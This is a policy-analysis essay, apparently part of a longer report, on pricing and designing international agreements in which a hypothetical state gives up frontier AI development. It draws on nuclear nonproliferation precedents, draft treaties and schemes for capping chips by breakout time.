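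## What retained capability does to the price of a deal

Estmark is too small to hold the major powers to an agreement by threatening to restart frontier AI development, so those powers would have to offer it enough to make signing worthwhile. How much they would have to offer depends partly on how much capability Estmark keeps.

### A simple pricing model

Suppose that frontier AI is worth *V* to Estmark over the ten years of the agreement. (*V* here is Estmark's own valuation, not the value of its promise to others.) Latency preserves a share *r* of that value, as income and as insurance. Estmark will sign only if it receives at least

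*V*(1 − *r*)

The payer, which could be one government or several, gains *B* if Estmark holds back and loses that gain if Estmark breaks out. Assume that the chance of a breakout is *r*². The payer will then offer at most *B*(1 − *r*²), and the joint gain, which the two sides divide between them when they settle the price, is

*B*(1 − *r*²) − *V*(1 − *r*)

The table uses invented numbers, with *V* = 100 and *B* = 160.

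| Share of value kept (*r*) | Least Estmark will accept | Most the payer will offer | Joint gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| 0.31 | 69 | 145 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint gain is highest when Estmark keeps a share *V*/2*B*, or 0.3125, of the value. Keeping 31 per cent lowers the least Estmark will accept by 31 and adds only about 15 to the payer's risk. Above that share, the risk grows faster than the saving. At twice the best share, the joint gain falls back to 60, the same as under complete surrender, so letting Estmark keep more than that is worse than complete surrender.

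Retained capability can also make possible a deal that would otherwise fail. If frontier AI were worth 180 to Estmark, it would not surrender it completely for the payer's maximum offer of 160. But if Estmark kept 56 per cent of the value, it would accept as little as 79, and the payer would offer up to 109.

These results depend on the assumption that a little latency is almost harmless. If the risk rose in proportion to *r* instead of *r*², the joint gain would be 60(1 − *r*), and it would be best for Estmark to keep nothing. Nobody has measured how the risk rises with *r*, but *r*² seems more plausible, because if Estmark closed its large data centres, it could keep its engineers and still be 21 months from a frontier model.

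Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that latency makes restraint easier to accept. Mattiacci and Jones, who studied why states give up nuclear weapons programmes, found that latency makes a state more likely to pursue a bomb but also more likely to reverse course. The second finding makes sense if a state gives up less by stopping when it knows that it could start again.

### Better detection and higher stakes

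Now suppose that the payer can stop a share *d* of breakouts in time, and that a breakout it fails to stop costs it *S*, which includes the lost benefit *B*. Its expected loss is then (1 − *d*)*Sr*², and the best share for Estmark to keep is

*r* = *V* ÷ [2(1 − *d*)*S*]

In the first example, *d* was zero and *S* was 160. If the payer can stop half of all breakouts, the best share doubles to 0.625 and the joint gain rises to 91, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If a breakout does twice as much damage, so *S* is 320, the best share falls to 0.16 and the joint gain to 68. If both changes happen together, the best share returns to 0.31.

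A payer that invests in inspectors can therefore let Estmark keep more and pay it less. This reasoning holds only until the payer can stop about 69 per cent of breakouts. Above that level, the formula gives a share greater than one, even though a state that kept all its capability would not have renounced anything.

### When the payer might cheat

Estmark could take the money and build anyway, but the payer could also break its word. Once Estmark has closed its data centres and lost its team, the payer can stop paying without fear that Estmark will restart. Estmark can foresee this, so it has good reason to refuse to give up everything in return for future payments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a similar problem among its open questions: what recourse there would be if an agreement were "broken by a party with unilateral control of AI development".

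In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the political scientist William Spaniel gives two main reasons why states build nuclear weapons even though a deal would leave both sides better off. One is that a state may expect to lose the ability to build them. Its rival would then stop making concessions, so the state builds while it can. Estmark might reason the same way if it expected to lose its supply of foreign chips.

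The United States' record gives other states reason to be suspicious. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the country had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government.

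### Deals backed by the ability to build

Spaniel argues that a deal can last if the state receiving concessions keeps the ability to build. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), a chapter of a later book, models bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if the state built them. The game has no final period, and building is costly. The state does not build if the rival can credibly threaten to attack. It also does not build if the weapons cost too much, so the rival doesn't need to offer concessions. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts. The concessions continue because the state would start building if they stopped. Both sides gain because they can share the money that the weapons would have cost.

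Spaniel had not expected this result. He got the idea from a speech in which President Obama offered Iran concessions for ending its nuclear programme, and he set out to prove that such diplomacy must fail.

Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of the theory, names Libya, South Korea and Australia as successful examples. It also explains why a deal requires the cost of building a bomb to fall in a middle range. If a bomb is too cheap, the state gains so much bargaining power that its rival loses interest in making concessions and may prefer to attack. A state can therefore benefit from making its own bomb more expensive to build. Estmark could likewise give up some latency to get an offer at all.

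The theory's assumptions fit AI badly. The post notes that the early version ruled out secret building, whereas Estmark could begin its forbidden run unnoticed. Estmark's agreement also has an end date. The biggest difference is that a frontier model, unlike a bomb, earns money, so Estmark and the payer would have no saved spending to share. A deal would therefore require the payer to value the added safety, *B*, more than Estmark values the models it gives up.

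In Spaniel's theory, the capability Estmark has before it signs increases the payment it can demand. The pricing model deals with the capability it keeps afterwards, which reduces its loss and therefore the payment it needs. When the agreement comes up for renewal, however, the capability it kept becomes a reason to demand more. A payer that saves 31 by letting Estmark keep its data centres may have to give some of that back ten years later.

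The other main reason Spaniel gives for failed deals is uncertainty. Suppose Estmark must give up everything, and the payer doesn't know whether frontier AI is worth 100 or 150 to it. An offer of 150 would succeed in either case and leave the payer with a gain of 10. An offer of 100 would leave the payer with a gain of 60, but Estmark would accept it only if its valuation were 100. If the chance of that is above one in six, the payer does better on average with the low offer, even though Estmark would refuse it and keep building if its valuation were 150.

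### Early deals, late deals and the gap between them

Bas and Coe are less optimistic about when states can agree. In their theory, a deal to stop a nuclear programme is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions, while a late one relies on the harsher threat of immediate conflict but must also offer the state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the history of nuclear deals and found support for them.

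*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) describes a similar situation without a deal, in which one state sees another's nuclear programme only imperfectly and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The outcome then depends heavily on chance, because the programme may advance, or the observer may discover its progress, at any time.

If AI followed the same pattern, Velland could be offered little for an early deal and Estmark much more for a late one. Velland might see that Estmark got more for being closer to the frontier, and build a data centre before agreeing to negotiate. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. It is probably stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the data centre would earn money even if the better offer never came.

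Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, also warned that paying allies to forgo enrichment and reprocessing carries a serious risk of moral hazard. Volpe argued that such offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a state has capabilities that are hard or expensive to trade away. That makes Saudi Arabia and Jordan better candidates than Japan or South Korea. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had accepted a ban on both technologies in their nuclear cooperation with the United States, but Washington had struggled to persuade Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to do the same.

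Volpe's account of late deals conflicts less with Bas and Coe's than it seems to. Volpe was writing about American allies, which Washington is reluctant even to sanction, while late deals in Bas and Coe's theory depend on a threat of immediate conflict. If the payer is Estmark's ally, it should therefore expect that its best chance of a deal came before Estmark built its large data centres and has already passed.

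### Instalments and trust funds

How a payer hands over the money can reduce the risk that either side cheats. Suppose Estmark keeps 31 per cent of the value and the two sides agree on a price of 80. Over ten years, Estmark gives up 6.9 a year, and its restraint is worth about 14.4 a year to the payer.

If the payer hands over the whole 80 up front, Estmark can break out immediately and keep the payment. Ten yearly instalments of 8 are safer, because Estmark gains 1.1 each year it stays. That gain assumes that a breakout is worth less to Estmark as the term runs out. If a breakout were worth 69 throughout the term, Estmark would do better to leave after the second instalment, because only 64 would remain to be paid.

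Instalments also tempt the payer to stop early, because it would get Estmark's restraint for free while Estmark rebuilt. If Estmark's breakout time is *T* years, a payer that stops gets free restraint worth 14.4*T*. If it continues for the remaining *n* years, it gets 6.4*n* after payments. Stopping is therefore better when *n* is less than about 2.25*T*. With a breakout time of six months, the payer is tempted only in the last 13 or 14 months. With a breakout time of 21 months and the same prices, it is tempted for almost the last four years. If the breakout time were more than about four and a half years, the payer would have reason to stop on the first day.

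Retained capability therefore acts as security for Estmark's income. The figures are invented, but they suggest a remedy. The two sides could extend the agreement by a year every year, so that the final instalment was always ten years away. The agreement would then be closer to Spaniel's game, which has no final period.

Another remedy is a trust fund. The payer would deposit the full 80 with a trustee at the start. The trustee would release a little each year and most of it at the end, or return the balance to the payer if Estmark broke out. Estmark would no longer need the ability to restart to be sure of getting paid, so it could safely give up more capability. A trustee can replace part of the latency that a state might otherwise insist on keeping.

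A trustee that both sides believe would be hard to find, because it would have to decide whether a breakout had occurred, probably on disputed evidence. The government of the country holding the money could seize or freeze it, as Western governments froze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A trust also works only for payments it can hold, such as cash, and not for a promise of defence.

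### Paying for a longer breakout time

A payer could also link each instalment to the breakout time that inspectors estimate, and pay more when it is longer. In the pricing model, the payment would be a fixed sum minus the payer's expected loss from a breakout, or *F* − 160*r*². Estmark would then choose the *r* that maximizes its payment plus the value of its retained capability, *F* − 160*r*² + 100*r*. That *r* is 0.3125, the share that also maximizes the joint gain. The payer would not need to know how much Estmark values frontier AI to get this result, but it would still have to set *F* high enough for Estmark to sign.

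In practice inspectors cannot measure *r* and could only roughly estimate breakout time. Better methods discovered elsewhere could also cut Estmark's breakout time from six months to four in three years, which would reduce its income even though it had kept every promise. It would be fairer to link payments to things Estmark controls, such as its chips, the connections between them and the size of its training team. The payer should also set the starting point from old records. Otherwise Estmark could buy chips just before the talks and charge for giving them up.

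### Losing benefits after a breakout

A payer could provide benefits that it can withdraw if Estmark breaks out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal of this kind by Trager and others, in which an international body would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Estmark would then risk losing markets as well as its annual payment.

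This means Estmark loses more if it breaks out, but it also makes cheating easier for the government providing the benefits. A government that can cut off benefits overnight after a breakout can also do so without one, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June. Estmark will discount such benefits and ask for more of them, unless an independent body has to confirm a breach before they can be cut off.

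### Chips and training as payment

Negotiators may prefer to offer technology instead of cash. The same review suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states behind the frontier, and that leading states might favour this because it would increase their share of the world market. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of civil nuclear aid. The proposal would combine regulation of frontier AI at home, wide sharing of the benefits, and limits on what states outside the arrangement can buy.

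But some of these gifts would increase the latency that the payer wants to reduce. Suppose the payer gives Estmark chips worth 40 instead of 40 in cash, and the chips raise *r* from 0.31 to 0.5. The payer's expected loss from a breakout goes up by 24, so the gift costs it 64 in total.

The effect of a gift to Velland would depend on what else the country had. A shipment of chips alone would leave its breakout time at 21 months, while a finished data centre would cut it to 11. If a training programme had also given Velland an experienced team, breakout would take about six months, as in Estmark. The training programme would not shorten breakout time on its own, so it could look harmless when the payer agreed to it, but it is the hardest gift to take back.

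### Evidence from civil nuclear aid

Fuhrmann found a similar problem in the nuclear field. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even seemingly innocent aid, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* adds that suppliers used this aid to strengthen alliances, weaken adversaries and secure oil, and unintentionally helped nuclear weapons spread. Its cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya.

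Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes part of this picture. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 per cent a year, against 0.25 per cent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the rates are 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without. But most of that gap disappears once Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity, and none of the nine statistical models shows a clear effect. A modest effect is still possible, because weapons programmes are rare and in one model the odds of starting one are about 40 per cent higher for countries with reactors.

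Miller agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also bring political restraints. A country that buys reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because it usually depends on a few foreign suppliers. When Miller was writing, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

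Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for research and training, while Miller counts power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller deliberately excludes research reactors and says that testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons would be "close to tautological". So the two disagree about power reactors, but Miller's results do little to weaken Fuhrmann's warning about training and research aid.

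For AI, this suggests that the side offering inducements should avoid those that teach people how to build models and prefer services that keep the recipient dependent on a supplier. The inference is loose because donated chips, unlike power reactors, can be used directly for the forbidden work.

### Access to models as payment

The most obvious service of this kind is hosted access, where the model stays on the payer's machines. A nuclear precedent is the fuel assurance, in which a supplier guarantees reactor fuel so that the customer has less reason to make its own. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes fuel assurances as one of many proposals for limiting the spread of fuel plants.

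*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a group of allied states and companies that train a frontier model together on a shared cluster. Users in the member states could then connect to the model directly, or a licensed organization in each state could receive a copy and serve it to local users. The second option is faster and harder for a foreign government to switch off, but it puts the weights in Estmark. The proposal would also let licensed organizations buy or receive the chips after training, which would make each of them better equipped to train a model of its own.

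Direct access also adds to latency, but much less. Estmark's engineers could use the hosted model to help design better training methods, or collect its answers and train their own model on them. The host could watch for this and limit heavy users. Access is cheap to provide because the host has already paid to train the model. A service worth 40 to Estmark might therefore cost the payer far less.

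The value of access to a host's models depends on who else has renounced frontier AI. If the host may build better models than Estmark may, access could be worth a great deal, but Estmark would have to accept the host's lead and trust it not to cut off the service. If everyone has stopped at the same level, the host can offer nothing that Estmark's own companies could not legally build, and the payer would have to pay most of the price in cash.

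## How much latency an agreement should allow

Besides settling on a price, Estmark and the payer have to write down what Estmark may keep. Published proposals for AI agreements differ widely on this. One would put nearly every large group of chips under inspection and ban the research that makes models better. Another would let dozens of companies reach the frontier, provided everyone can watch them. The negotiators who dealt with Iran started with the warning time they wanted, then calculated how much equipment Iran could keep.

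### Allowing very little

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a strict, detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) would cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

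A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Estmark's limit. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using older models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but could add at most 10²³ FLOP of further training to them.

Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared, monitored sites. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and get approval before moving any. A separate ban would cover research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and that this is few enough for interviews and whistleblowers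 to help with enforcement.

Each rule would remove a different part of Estmark's latency.

| Rule | What Estmark would lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Practice at large runs, and new models near the frontier | Its existing models |
| No more than 10²³ FLOP of further training | Much of the head start from a strong downloaded model | The right to run that model |
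| Large clusters only at declared sites | Secret use of its chips | The chips |
| No research on more capable models | Gains from new methods and, in time, the team's skills | Whatever people remember or have recorded |

The limit on further training closes a gap in Estmark's own agreement, which allows dozens of runs like Alibaba's Qwen-CUA. Under this draft, one such run would use up most or all of the allowance.

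But even this treaty would leave Estmark with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Estmark left openly, it would need six months to reach the forbidden model, or 11 if its team had dispersed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that keeping chips makes breakout time too short. If states instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues let states keep the chips so that people can continue using today's AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement to stop a breakout. This compromise is defensible, but it leaves other governments only months to act.

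Much of the agreement's protection comes from the research ban. If research cut the compute needed sixfold each year, then after three years the time 16 uninspected H100s need to match Estmark's forbidden model would fall from about 500 years to a little over two. Scher and colleagues assume a slower, threefold annual rate, but note that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

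### Allowing a measured amount

Negotiators of an AI agreement could work out how many chips and staff to allow a state, as was done for Iran's centrifuges in the 2015 nuclear deal. The agreement would also need terms for withdrawal, because a state that is free to withdraw immediately gives little warning, however few chips it has.

Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. That notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

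The value of the notice depends on what Estmark is allowed to do during the notice period. With no notice requirement, Estmark needs six months to produce the model. If it can clear its data centres and run its experiments during the four months' notice, only the training run and refinement remain, and it has the model seven months after giving notice. If it is not allowed to prepare, it has the model after ten months. So a four-month notice period adds only one month of warning unless the treaty also freezes preparation and keeps the inspectors in place until the period ends.

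Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the others agree. Omitting the clause would therefore make an exit unlawful but no slower. North Korea tested a bomb even though many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not recognize its withdrawal.

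Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed term not to be renewed could spend the last part of it preparing to restart. Estmark's latency would then grow just as its obligations were about to end.

### Allowing much in the open

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, under a deal called Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. All AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Development continues slowly and openly, so the parties don't renounce frontier AI in the usual sense, but they do give up the chance to get ahead in secret.

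Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. Auditors would check that chip makers sold only to licensed customers, and each power would help inspect the other's data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the planners think they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

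Many chips would still remain. A supplement to the plan, quoted in *additional research for plan a*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the scenario, a secret programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide. That is five times Estmark's whole stock, and enough to finish Estmark's forbidden run in about six days.

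A programme of that size could soon have the best model in the world under a strict halt. Under Plan A, it would have 0.25 per cent of the world's compute, and the companies working in the open would probably stay well ahead of it. The same hidden chips are therefore more dangerous when everyone else has stopped, which seems the best argument for openness.

Openness also helps the secret programme, which can read every published method. Even the most permissive plan would therefore have the parties restrict research on better algorithms, so that progress comes mainly from adding compute, which is harder to obtain secretly.

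Plan A enforces the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each power's data centres would stand where the other could destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the host countries would bargain for their own interests, and that vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability. Schelling's worry about rearmament applies here too, because a government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to strike first.

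Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains how to watch compute and threaten it but gives no real procedures for making decisions. If nobody had settled who decides how to respond to a suspicious run, the warning time would be wasted even if inspectors reported the run on its first day.

### What nuclear suppliers have allowed

Nuclear suppliers have never applied one rule to everyone. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It also adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more power to look for undeclared work. Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* describes such terms as the "gold standard". Of the 26 nuclear cooperation agreements the United States has in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan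 meet that standard (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*).

Japan may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. South Korea, also an American ally with a large nuclear industry, has long asked for similar freedom. *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (Kim, 2026) recounts that when South Korea and the United States revised their nuclear agreement in 2015, Seoul sought advance consent for both activities but did not get it.

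*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that Washington became more willing at a summit in October 2025, and that formal talks on carrying out the summit's agreements began in June 2026. The talks have achieved little on enrichment and reprocessing. In early November, *韓·美 원자력 협력 교착에… KNA, 美 로비업체와 계약* (김, 2026) reported that a South Korean nuclear export association had hired a Washington lobbying firm, apparently in part because of these issues. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and *높아진 '핵잠수함, 농축·재처리 허들' 어떻게 넘어야 하나* (유, 2026) reports that observers expect this to make wider rights even harder to obtain.

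Saudi Arabia has obtained terms that South Korea would like. The agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, subject to a two-year joint study. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the text could permit enrichment up to 20 per cent and does not require the Additional Protocol. The extra inspections that replace it would cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Reaching 20 per cent takes most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material, so this would be a very generous allowance, especially for a country with no power reactor. The crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow suit if Iran built a bomb.

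The agreement may still not lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force in December but warns that the new Congress could obstruct it. President Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and so normalize relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement's text. Menton doubts that the joint study would find a commercial or security case for enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia.

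### Whether unequal allowances can last

South Korea's experience shows that an unequal allowance can last a long time. The United States withheld its consent to South Korean enrichment for more than twenty years, according to AGSI. It could do so because South Korea depends on it for defence and nuclear cooperation. But Seoul never came to regard the terms as fair, and a better offer to Saudi Arabia revived the complaint. Four days after the Saudi signing, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called for South Korea's own rights to be upgraded.

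The Emirates protected themselves against this embarrassment with a clause that, Menton notes, allows their agreement to be revised if a neighbour gets more permissive terms from the United States. Saudi Arabia regards the Emirati terms as a voluntary exception that must not become the rule in the region, according to AGSI. So the strictest terms in the Gulf may be loosened after the Saudi agreement, even though the Emirates have kept their promise.

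This suggests that Estmark should ask for a similar clause in an AI agreement, and that the payer should think hard before granting one. The clause would make signing early less risky for Estmark, since no later signatory could end up with a better bargain. But one generous deal, perhaps made for commercial reasons, could then loosen all the others. The payer's leverage may also not last as long as Washington's has in nuclear matters. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive AI chips, a state that dislikes its allowance will have another supplier.

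### Comparing the answers

The table compares the three approaches by how they would affect a state like Estmark. The measured version assumes a minimum breakout time of twelve months.

| | Very little | A measured amount | Much, in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an open breakout | 6 to 11 months while the chips remain | 12 months, if the estimate is right | Short, because companies are already at the frontier |
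| Cost to the state | High, with no better general models for years | High, because it loses most of its chips or its team | Low |
| Verifiability | Good for large clusters, poor for research | Good for declared chips, poor for staff | Good for declared compute |
| Fairness | Equal compute limits, unequal votes | Equal warning time, unequal equipment | Laggards may catch up |
| Durability as costs fall | Depends on the research ban | Needs repeated cuts | Better, while the open companies stay ahead |

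Verification looks feasible for all three if governments start early. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could check rules on data-centre AI within a few years of serious effort. They would need special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that on-site inspectors can often substitute for the hardware until it is ready. It also warns that developers can spread a training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch quite small sites.

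Fairness is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues would apply the same compute limits to everyone, but the agreement's governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Velland would have to accept inspectors from two countries whose laboratories had already trained frontier models. Plan A treats laggards better by letting them catch up, though the United States and China would still hold most of the means of enforcement.

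A measured amount of latency seems the best choice for Estmark in the first year or two. It gives the neighbours more warning than a strict treaty that leaves all the chips in place, and it lets Estmark choose which assets to give up. It also fits the pricing model, in which the best deal let Estmark keep some of its capability. Plan A would suit Estmark's companies better, but it only works if the United States and China sign it, and Estmark cannot make them sign.

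### A limit written as a minimum breakout time

A clause could require each party to stay at least twelve months away from having any model as capable as one that 10²⁶ FLOP could have trained at signing. Because the target is a level of capability, a party whose methods improve would have to account for the time they save. Twelve months would give inspectors three months to notice a breakout, governments three months to decide on a response, and a rival laboratory like Estmark's six months to restart. In Gan's game, an agreement needed a window of about seven months, so twelve leaves some margin.

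To turn the twelve months into an allowance, take Estmark's earlier stages and suppose that the experiments slow down as much as the training run when it has fewer chips. With *N* chips and an intact team, its breakout time in months is

*B* = 1 + 3 × (100,000 ÷ *N*) + 2

The first month is for converting the data centres, the middle term covers experiments and training, and the last two months are for refinement. For *B* to reach 12 months, Estmark must cut its stock to about 33,000 H100-equivalents. If it instead disbands the team, the first term rises from one month to six, so it may keep 75,000.

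Velland has no team, so it too could have 75,000 chips, more than twice as many as Estmark could have if it kept its team. This would answer the usual complaint that arms control favours the leaders. Estmark's companies would surely complain instead that the rule punished them for being good at their work. Velland's allowance would have to fall if its engineers gained experience.

The chip allowance also has to fall as methods improve. The table shows how many H100-equivalents Estmark could keep with its team intact.

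| Years after signing | Compute needed falls sixfold a year | Compute needed falls twofold a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 5,600 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 930 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 150 | 4,200 |

These cuts should happen by default. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either power can veto it. Any disagreement therefore restores the looser threshold. It would be safer to schedule a cut every six months that takes effect unless the parties agree on a smaller one. Data-centre owners would also know the schedule before borrowing to build, which might avoid another Aomori.

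### Where such a limit fails

The limit depends heavily on the annual rate of progress, which nobody knows well. Suppose the parties assume twofold progress and the true rate is sixfold. After one year Estmark legally has 17,000 chips, but its breakout time is six months, half the warning the agreement was meant to guarantee. If they assume sixfold progress and the true rate is twofold, Estmark scraps two-thirds of its permitted chips unnecessarily.

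Staff are harder to count than chips. If Estmark disbanded its team but a stored model and the company archive halved the time needed to assemble a new one, its 75,000 chips would give it a breakout time of nine months. A cautious neighbour would allow only 33,000 chips whatever Estmark said about its engineers, and Estmark would then have little reason to dismiss them. The estimate of breakout time also covers only the chips that inspectors know about, just as estimates for Iran covered only declared plants.

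The largest powers would not accept such an allowance either. The 33,000 chips that Estmark could keep are about 2 per cent of the number xAI has at Colossus 2 alone. The United States and China might instead agree to locks on their chips, or to larger allowances for themselves. Estmark would probably tolerate a larger American allowance while it depended on American chips, as South Korea has tolerated Japan's, but it would likely reopen the question at every renewal.

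At the sixfold rate, the permitted number falls to 930 chips within two years. Better methods would let Estmark's hospitals and banks run a 2026 model on fewer chips, but they would also want better models, and few governments could hold a modern economy to so few chips. The parties would then have to enforce a ban on research, let the frontier advance in the open, or accept less than twelve months' warning. They would do well to choose one of these at signing, while they still have most of the twelve months' warning.
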